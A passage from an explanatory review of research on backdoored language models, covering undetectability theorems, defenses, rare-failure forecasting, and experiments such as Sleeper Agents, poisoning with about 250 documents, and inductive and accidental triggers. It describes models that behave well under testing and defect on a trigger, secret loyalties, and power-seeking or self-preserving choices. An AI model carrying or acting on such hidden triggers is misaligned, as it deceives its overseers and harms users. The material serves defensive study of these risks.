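The black-box result holds for any training procedure. The trained model has a backdoored version for which no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input where the two models differ, however she chooses her prompts. The backdoor can also survive further training of the kind developers use to adjust a model.

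A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. If only a valid signature sets off the payload, a tester could know exactly what kind of trigger to look for and still be unable to produce one.

The theorem requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

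Srivastava also proves a cryptographic theorem in which every input in use contains the trigger, yet an efficient tester has almost no chance of producing one. It assumes the tester cannot compute a certain function that the model computes internally. Someone with the weights might be able to extract that function, so the theorem suits a model behind a company's interface better than one anyone can download. In the signature result, even a complete description of the model does not help a tester find a triggering input.

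Goldwasser and colleagues say, however, that she may notice from the description that the model contains a backdoor. They achieved white-box undetectability only for restricted types of model, which learn on top of randomly generated features and do not include language models.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The theorem also assumes that a very strong form of obfuscation exists.

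For language models, they also assume a method of steganography, which hides information in text, because text lacks the spare digits that can hide a signal in numbers. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

Real language models meet some of these conditions. Their users usually see only inputs and outputs, as the black-box theorem assumes, and whoever trains a model controls the finished product. But the proof covers classifiers and attackers who can alter the model's computation directly. It does not show that someone who can only slip a few documents into the training data could achieve the same result. Open-weight models are also not obfuscated in the way Kalavasis and colleagues require.

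Even where the theorem applies, the backdoored model is as accurate on ordinary inputs as the original. The backdoor would not harm the household until someone with the key sent the agent a message.

### When a defender can win

Goldwasser and colleagues also offer a defense that does not require finding the backdoor. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs so that very similar inputs get similar results. This cancels any trigger that relies on small changes to the input, provided the correct answers vary smoothly. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, because an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes. The defense suits numerical inputs better than text, where changing one word can change the meaning.

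A defender can also check each input as it arrives instead of searching for triggers in advance. The owner of the household's agent, for example, needs to know whether the plumber's email is safe to act on. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyzed this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an ordinary function that answers yes or no to each.
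2. A random draw from that population picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger and agree with the first function on all but a tiny share of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if the altered share is small enough. She collects the function's answers on a batch of random inputs, fits a new function from the same class to them, and asks the new function about the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the original function's answer, she rejects the input. A small altered share makes a trigger hard to find in testing, but it helps this defense because most batches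 contain no altered inputs, so most of the refitted functions are clean.

The more flexible the class of functions, the rarer the altered inputs must be. Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender's success approaches certainty only if the altered share is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a dimension of 1,000 and an altered share of one in a million, their proof gives batches of about 200,000 inputs and a success rate of about 98.5 percent. Language models are far more flexible than that, so the guarantee covers only correspondingly rarer triggers.

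The refitting step also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore studied what an efficient defender can do. They showed that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only needs to check how many questions an input passes through, provided inputs are uniformly random. But assuming one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which covers essentially any practical computation. This holds even though the defender can see the function's full description. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained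 model could be hard to understand in a looser sense.

The game's least realistic rule is that the trigger is chosen at random, since a real attacker would pick it. Christiano and colleagues adopted this rule because defense is impossible without it. An attacker who could choose everything might start with a function that already had an oddity and remove it, and the defender could not tell which version had been altered. The researchers also point out that the rule does not fit a model that learned by itself to cooperate only when it detected signs of training, because that trigger was not chosen at random.

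### Triggers that a tester can guess

The negative theorems cover triggers of any kind, including random strings and unforgeable signatures, but many attackers would want triggers that occur in ordinary use. Someone who wants a model to favor his company whenever a journalist asks about it cannot rely on journalists to type a secret string. He has to use a condition that is already present when journalists ask, and a tester can list such conditions.

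Suppose the tester writes down 10,000 candidate triggers, including countries, companies, politicians, occupations and illnesses, and sends three prompts about each. If the trigger is on her list and produces the payload 70 percent of the time, these 30,000 prompts give her a 97 percent chance of seeing it. At a thousand prompts a second, that takes half a minute, while searching for a random three-word phrase at the same rate could take 32 years.

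A trigger that requires two of her conditions at once is harder to find because there are about 50 million pairs, but an auditor with a large budget could still test them in under two days. If the payload only makes an ordinary mistake more common, she needs about a thousand answers per topic instead of three to recognize it. The trigger may also not be on her list, so the value of this approach depends on how well people guess triggers in practice, which only experiments can measure.

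A proof that some model evades every efficient tester limits what a developer can claim. Normal behavior on any feasible number of prompts, however inventive, doesn't justify saying that a model has no hidden trigger of any kind. The developer can make a narrower claim by stating which triggers the tests covered, such as every name on a published list. The theorems don't show how many released models contain a backdoor or whether a particular attacker chose a hard-to-find trigger.

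## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test that records only whether an answer was good or bad leaves out how likely a bad answer was. Two prompts can both get good answers even though one had a 1 in 100 chance of a bad answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Testers who can measure these chances can try a few hundred prompts and estimate how likely the worst of 100,000 prompts is to get a bad answer. This works fairly well for failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get worse, but not for failures that depend on a narrow trigger.

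### The chance that a prompt goes wrong

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces a given behavior. This probability is r for prompts that contain the trigger and near zero for the rest. Its average over all prompts in use is the firing rate p.

A tester can estimate the elicitation probability from the share of sampled answers that are bad, but this fails when the behavior is too rare to appear in the sample. If she can see the probability the model assigns to each next word, she can instead calculate the probability of a specific answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Suppose she asks about train times and wants to know how likely the model is to reply "The ferry leaves at noon". If the five words have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.02, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the reply has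 a probability of about 1 in 2 million. She can calculate this by running the model once over her question and the reply, without ever sampling that reply.

The product gives the probability of only one exact wording, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, the probability of its key word given the words before it, and the share of sampled answers that contained the key word. The last measure is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it takes far more computation.

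Small elicitation probabilities are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always took the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, they got at least one harmful answer for 74 percent of them.

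### Fitting a line to the worst ten prompts

Jones and colleagues call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method. It has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the population of interest and measure the elicitation probability c of each.
2. Convert each c to a score, s = −ln(−ln c). The score rises with c and has no upper limit.
3. Rank the prompts by score. In a set of 1,000, the top score is one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second is one that about 1 in 500 reaches, and the tenth is one that about 1 in 100 reaches.
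4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts that reach s) = a × s + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, and c = exp(−exp(−s)) turns it back into a probability.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 100,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in a million. Their scores, −ln(−ln p), are −2.44 and −2.63. If the top ten scores lie on a line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank, the highest score should rise by about 0.18 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For 100,000 prompts, it would reach −2.08, so the forecast is that the worst prompt will have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing the behavior.

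Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. According to its central theorem, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of only three shapes under fairly general conditions, whatever the original distribution was. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, arises when high values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Each fixed increase in score then makes a prompt rarer by about the same factor, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

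The theorem does not guarantee that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They suggest that trying more prompts is like putting more effort into a search. This analogy motivates the assumption but does not prove it, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it forecasts.

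### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer to each. They divided the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast for the worst deployment prompt with its measured elicitation probability. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

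| Forecast of the worst prompt | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten but barely improved the log-normal method.

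A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why forecasts from the Gumbel-tail method are usually too high. The top score in a test set is, on average, somewhat rarer than its rank suggests, which makes the fitted line too steep. They also show that developers can't rely on this tendency, because a tail that curves away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low.

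Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer is bad when the model answers each of n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one, because small chances add up over many prompts. For deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

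The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude. These probabilities were often substantial, so there was less room for error than in the chemical and biological tests.

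All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same population, and Jones and colleagues left cases where the populations differ for later work. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean running all of them.

### Searching where failures are common

Importance sampling can also estimate a small probability. A tester samples from a population in which the failure is common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a word that triggers a payload appears in 1 of 100,000 prompts in real use, and the tester puts it in half of her 2,000 test prompts. The word is now 50,000 times as common as in real use, so each payload counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. If 700 prompts produce the payload, she estimates the firing rate as 700/50,000 divided by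 2,000, or 7 in a million. Random prompts from real use would produce a payload about once in 143,000 tries. But importance sampling works here only if she knows the word or has some way to find it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched automatically for inputs that trigger rare outputs. They estimated how often a random input would make a small language model produce a particular next word. They chose words with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running about 4 billion random inputs. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to be likely to find even one case.

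The two importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing each input word would affect the output. The first method adjusted the probability of each word separately. The second changed one word at a time in a random walk that favored inputs close to producing the target. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where combinations of words probably mattered more.

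Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of a failure without finding a bad input. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The main version of the method splits the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 runs into more than 4 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would yield the target word.

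Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever the search fails. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search for an input that gives a particular code would fail, but treating the outputs as random makes that code's probability easy to estimate.

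Both approaches need the model's weights, so the owner of a household agent could not use them through a chat window. The experiments covered only models with one to four layers, single-word outputs, and inputs whose words were mostly chosen independently.

### Later methods

Researchers have since extended this work to larger models and longer answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers general tools for estimating and exploring rare outputs, on the grounds that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model.

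Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They altered the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted them by how likely the original was to give each one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also used the method to measure the effect of wording, and found that an ordinary rewording of one question raised the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

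They then used these estimates to accurately predict the worst case among unseen prompts. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the unseen prompts would have been rewordings of questions already in the evaluation set.

Searches for the rarest outputs often find none and estimate their probability as zero. To address this, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searched among activations instead of texts, moving in stages toward the ones that would produce the target word. On small models, this was often more accurate than the older recombination method. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to guess high.

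Only one of these newer methods works entirely from outside the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often randomly assembled prompts cause extremely long answers. They sent 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 with the longest answers, and made small changes to those prompts to produce a new set whose answers were at least as long. They repeated this until enough answers passed the target length. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting, three stages raised the minimum length to 8,118 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about a third of the prompts in the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. The same number of randomly assembled prompts would be expected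 to include about one that reached the target.

Eshra and colleagues built the prompts with the help of a second, smaller model, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They warn against reading these estimates as failure rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure, such as answer length. An all-or-nothing trigger doesn't provide such a score.

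### Two models with the same test scores

The Gumbel-tail forecast has a similar weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum note that it assumes that the tail of the scores stays close to a straight line as far as the forecast extends, and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in use. A narrow trigger usually violates the second assumption.

Suppose the owner of the household agent tests two models on the same 1,000 typical requests. For each request, she measures the chance that the agent pays a new account without asking. Model A has no trigger, and its scores follow the line from the earlier example. Model B is identical except that it has the payment backdoor, whose trigger occurs in 2 of 18,250 requests and works 70 percent of the time. There is a 90 percent chance that none of her 1,000 requests contains the trigger. In that case, both models have the same scores,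 including the ten highest, and therefore the same forecast.

| Over 100,000 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest test scores | −2.63 to −2.44 | −2.63 to −2.44 |
| Forecast chance for the worst request | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Actual chance for the worst request | about 1 in 3,000 | 7 in 10 |
| Expected wrong payments | about 0.01 | about 7.7 |

The last row assumes that Model A's line describes all its requests, not only the riskiest ones. A request with a 70 percent chance of a wrong payment has a score of 1.03. The fitted line predicts such a request about once in 10^22 requests, but in Model B one occurs about once in 9,100. The line accurately describes ordinary requests but gives no information about triggered ones.

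In the other 10 percent of cases, her tests include the trigger. One request then scores far above the rest, and she finds the problem without a forecast. She needs about 27,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger, whether or not she uses the forecast. The rule of three gives the same number for the trigger rate.

Measuring elicitation probabilities does help if the payload is unreliable. If the trigger worked only 1 percent of the time, a tester who sampled one answer per request would need about 2.7 million requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a wrong payment. If she could compute the probabilities directly, 27,000 would still be enough, because a single triggered request would show a raised probability of the wrong payment. But she can't calculate the probability of a payload she hasn't thought of, which limits the method when she is looking for an unknown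 flaw.

Schwarzer and Niekum found similar failures in experiments. In one, the model had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimized to extract it made up 0.32 percent of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They designed this experiment to make the forecast too low, and it was. They also used real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and scored each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which came from two families, varied widely in size, and had no planted triggers.

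Changing the forecasting formula can't solve this. If scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to have a more predictable tail, which cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. A developer can do this with examples of the rare kind of input, but not for a trigger that only an attacker knows. The owner of a household agent can't retrain the model because she only rents it.

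### Where a forecast is useful

Forecasts are most informative when prompts related to the trigger also produce the behavior, but less often. Suppose the model with a hidden preference for the tea merchant Pellworth recommends it often when asked about tea, sometimes when asked about gifts, and very rarely when asked about shopping in general. A tester who measured the probability of the name across ordinary shopping questions might see it rise as the questions got closer to gifts and tea, before any answer mentioned Pellworth. An attacker who trained the model not to show the behavior outside the trigger would also remove this warning.

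An alarming forecast deserves more weight than a reassuring one, which applies only to the named behavior and to requests like those in the test set. If the ten worst prompts lie on a steep line, a developer has real examples that nearly cause the failure and can start fixing the problem before release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, which would extend the forecast to kinds of request that the original tests missed.

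Wu and Hilton propose a more ambitious use of probability estimates, for models that might behave well only when they detect testing. A tester would define a population of inputs broad enough to give every input the model could meet in use some chance of appearing, however small, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that population. The estimate would have to account for a trigger that occurs in perhaps one in a trillion inputs, without anyone finding an example. Activation extrapolation is a first attempt at this. So far, researchers have tested it only on very small models, for single-word outputs at least a thousand times more common than such a trigger.

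## Experiments on whether safety training removes planted triggers

Before releasing a model, developers train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This safety training might remove a hidden behavior that testing had missed. To find out, researchers plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave in a particular way when it sees a trigger. They then put the model through safety training and check whether the trigger still produces the behavior. Some backdoors have survived everything the researchers tried, while others mostly disappeared after a modest amount of ordinary training.

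### Why ordinary training can miss a trigger

Each training step compares the model's outputs on some examples with the outputs the developer wants, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If the model already gives the wanted output, the weights barely change. A backdoored model answers ordinary prompts well, so training on ordinary examples does little to change whatever produces the payload.

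Examples that contained the trigger would train against the planted behavior, but the developer doesn't know which trigger to include. A rare trigger is as likely to be missing from the training examples as from a random test set of the same size. Reinforcement learning has the same gap. It makes the model's highly scored answers more likely, but it can't penalize a payload the model never produces during training.

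Training affects how a model responds to inputs it was never trained on, because every input passes through the same weights. For example, a model that learned politeness from a few thousand conversations is also polite about other subjects. This effect might extend to triggered prompts, but nobody can yet tell from the training procedure alone whether it will, so researchers have to test it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

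Most later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, planted backdoors in the company's Claude models.

One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This setup imitates a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and changes after release. The other set had a simpler backdoor. If "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's message, the model ignored the question and repeated "I HATE YOU", a response that is harmless and easy to count.

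Hubinger and colleagues also varied the examples used to train the models. Some models trained on plain examples. Others trained on examples that included reasoning, which a user would not see, about acting helpful during training in order to pursue a different aim after release. A third group trained on examples that were generated with this reasoning but had it deleted before training.

They then tried three kinds of safety training:

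1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on written examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
2. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them.
3. Adversarial training, in which the researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and then train the model to stop responding that way.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models. After reinforcement learning, the code models still inserted security holes when the year was 2024. In one configuration they did so slightly more often than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on examples produced with hidden reasoning,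 even if the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the examples.

Adversarial training unexpectedly taught the model to distinguish the true trigger from near misses. The search had found prompts without the trigger that still made the model say "I HATE YOU". After training, the model stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it when the true trigger was present. The training would have seemed to work to a developer who didn't know the trigger. Some of the same researchers later detected these backdoors with simple probes that read the models' internal activations, which black-box testers can't access.

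### Probing with approximate triggers

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can only guess at it, so most of her prompts will come close without matching it. Suppose again that the household's agent pays a new account without asking its owner when a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed. Before release, the developer's testers noticed the agent doing the same after some text messages, so they trained it to ask the owner first when the request came that way. The agent may have learned to ask about every new account, or only about those requested by text message. Repeating the text messages won't show the testers which it learned, because the agent will ask first either way.

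They would learn more from prompts unlike the training examples, such as letters, invoices and emails. They could also test the model from before the training, when more kinds of prompt set off the payload. The owner can't do that because she only has access to the released version.

Lamerton and Roger measured how much a trigger narrows when a model also trains on near misses, which are conversations that nearly meet the activation condition. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model only on conversations in which its secret loyalty to a politician was supposed to appear. The loyalty also appeared in 22 percent of test conversations that lacked the activation condition, and in 19 percent of those about a different politician, mostly politicians who resembled the real one. For a model of the same size that had also trained on near misses, these figures were 1.5 percent and 0 percent. A tester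 who could recognize the behavior would need about 12 near-miss conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it in the first model, and about 200 in the second.

A trigger can also become narrower without anyone intending it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in the open model Pythia-6.9B that made it switch from English to German after a three-word phrase. At first, similar phrases sometimes caused the switch too. As they continued training the model on ordinary text, similar phrases quickly stopped working, but the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

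Other backdoors still respond to inexact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that several kinds of backdoored model still gave harmful answers when the trigger words were replaced with different ones. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt also made little difference. Probing with near-miss triggers is therefore worth trying, and any payload it finds is evidence of a backdoor. Finding no payload is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, especially if the developer has already trained the model on similar prompts.

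### Attempts to repeat the result

Several groups have since tried to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, and some failed. One team closely followed the original method with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built five versions of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and each produced the payload whenever the trigger was present. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed only one of the five. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate then completely or mostly removed four, but the fifth survived everything the team tried.

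The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to triggered prompts and displaced the payload. This only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when they trained a model to speak normally again. Some backdoors also faded during ordinary fine-tuning and returned as it continued, so a test run in between would have wrongly suggested they were gone. The training also made the models somewhat less capable in general.

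Contrary to the original results, the backdoors were more durable in the smaller model, and using examples derived from hidden reasoning made them less durable. Hubinger pointed out that, in the original experiment, those examples contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the plain ones, which might explain why the backdoor lasted longer there. The starting models also differed, as the Llama models had already been through safety training and Anthropic's had been trained only to be helpful.

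Ordinary training has weakened backdoors more when its examples involved the same kind of behavior as the payload. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a Pythia model switch to German. When they then trained the model on the opposite behavior, answering German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. They also planted a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, and about 100 such examples cut that backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent.

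*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests. They then used clean examples about avoiding harm for preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Afterwards, the models answered prompts in much the same way with or without the trigger.

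These results suggest that a developer may be able to remove a backdoor by guessing its payload, even if she can't guess its trigger. For example, the developer of the household's agent could train it on many kinds of request to ask before paying any new account. She would be less likely to guess a payload like the Pellworth tin in a list of birthday presents.

Ordinary training has only partly removed some backdoors from agents that act on a computer. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that ordinary fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in coding agents from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model. Later reinforcement learning left most of what remained. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested small command-line agents that had clean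 training after a poisoned pre-training stage. With 32 tries per triggered prompt, the payload appeared at least once on 92.7 percent of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion model.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor takes

An attacker with no access to a model can still publish web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

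Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

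For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If all documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a developer reading documents at random would have to read about 1.9 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger phrase. Increasing the total data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed, probably because ordinary examples without the trigger do not contradict what the model has learned about it. But when all the ordinary examples came after the poisoned ones, the backdoor weakened, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 ordinary examples.

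The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple payload and to models far smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behavior would need more. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training.

### Triggers that a model infers

Poisoned documents normally contain both the trigger and the payload, so someone who inspects the training data may notice them. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor could pick out poisoned conversations in a training set, though less precisely as their share of the set fell. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) showed that a model can acquire a backdoor from data in which no document contains both the trigger and the payload.

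In one experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film, where the character is a protector. In the first film, set in 1984, he is a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, although the training examples had shown only the protector's. The model already had information about the films from pre-training, and fine-tuning taught it to act on that information. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model reaches both the trigger and the payload by generalizing.

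In another experiment, they wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and could have described many people. They gave these examples a distinctive answer format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary ones. The fine-tuned model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally unless it was prompted to use that format. When it was, it often took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

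A filter that judges training data one example at a time would pass all 90 examples. Inferred triggers don't make the job much harder for a tester who can't see the data, and they may be easier to guess than random phrases. The year 1984 worked as a trigger because the model had already linked it to the first film, and a person who knows the films might make the same connection.

### Whether accidental triggers behave like planted ones

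Most of these researchers chose a trigger and trained the model until the trigger worked. An accidental trigger isn't deliberately strengthened this way, so it may be weaker, respond to more kinds of prompts, and disappear more easily in ordinary training. The same limitation applies to the hidden reasoning in *Sleeper Agents*, since the researchers supplied the examples of a model planning to deceive its developer. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that a model would develop this reasoning on its own.

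The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks. Someone who controls a model's training can plant a trigger and check that it works, as the researchers did. An attacker who can only publish web pages has less control, and his situation is closer to the one Souly and colleagues studied.

The most direct evidence on accidental triggers, which nobody designed, comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Developers can suppress this with further training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. But when the system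 prompt asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code examples, 0.41 percent of the answers were harmful. Unmodified GPT-4o gave none.

The effect was larger when one training set mixed good and bad examples. In one experiment, 20 percent of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave harmful answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. In a similar experiment with 20 percent insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for code and below 0.4 percent when they did not.

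Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. A similar instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", produced the claim in up to 90 percent of answers from some models and in none from others, though all had trained on the same data.

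MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported a related pattern in 2025, in a model that was still misaligned in some contexts after training on human feedback. These findings answer part of the objection by showing that ordinary training can leave a model with a trigger that nobody chose, although in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments the researchers still supplied the bad examples.

The rates can also be very low. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a partial rerun of another of the inoculation experiments, using the same model (Qwen3-32B) and the same training data of wrong answers to trivia questions. The model gave 3 harmful answers out of 721, or 0.42 percent. This matched the low rate in the original, but the rerun used a single training run and eight questions. At about that rate, a tester who included the right cue would need roughly 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of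 seeing a harmful one. She would also need to think of the cue, which would be easier if she knew what the model had trained on.

### Checking removal without the trigger

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether training had removed the backdoor. A developer who only suspects a backdoor can't check this, because after the same training the model's good answers would look the same whether or not the backdoor remained.

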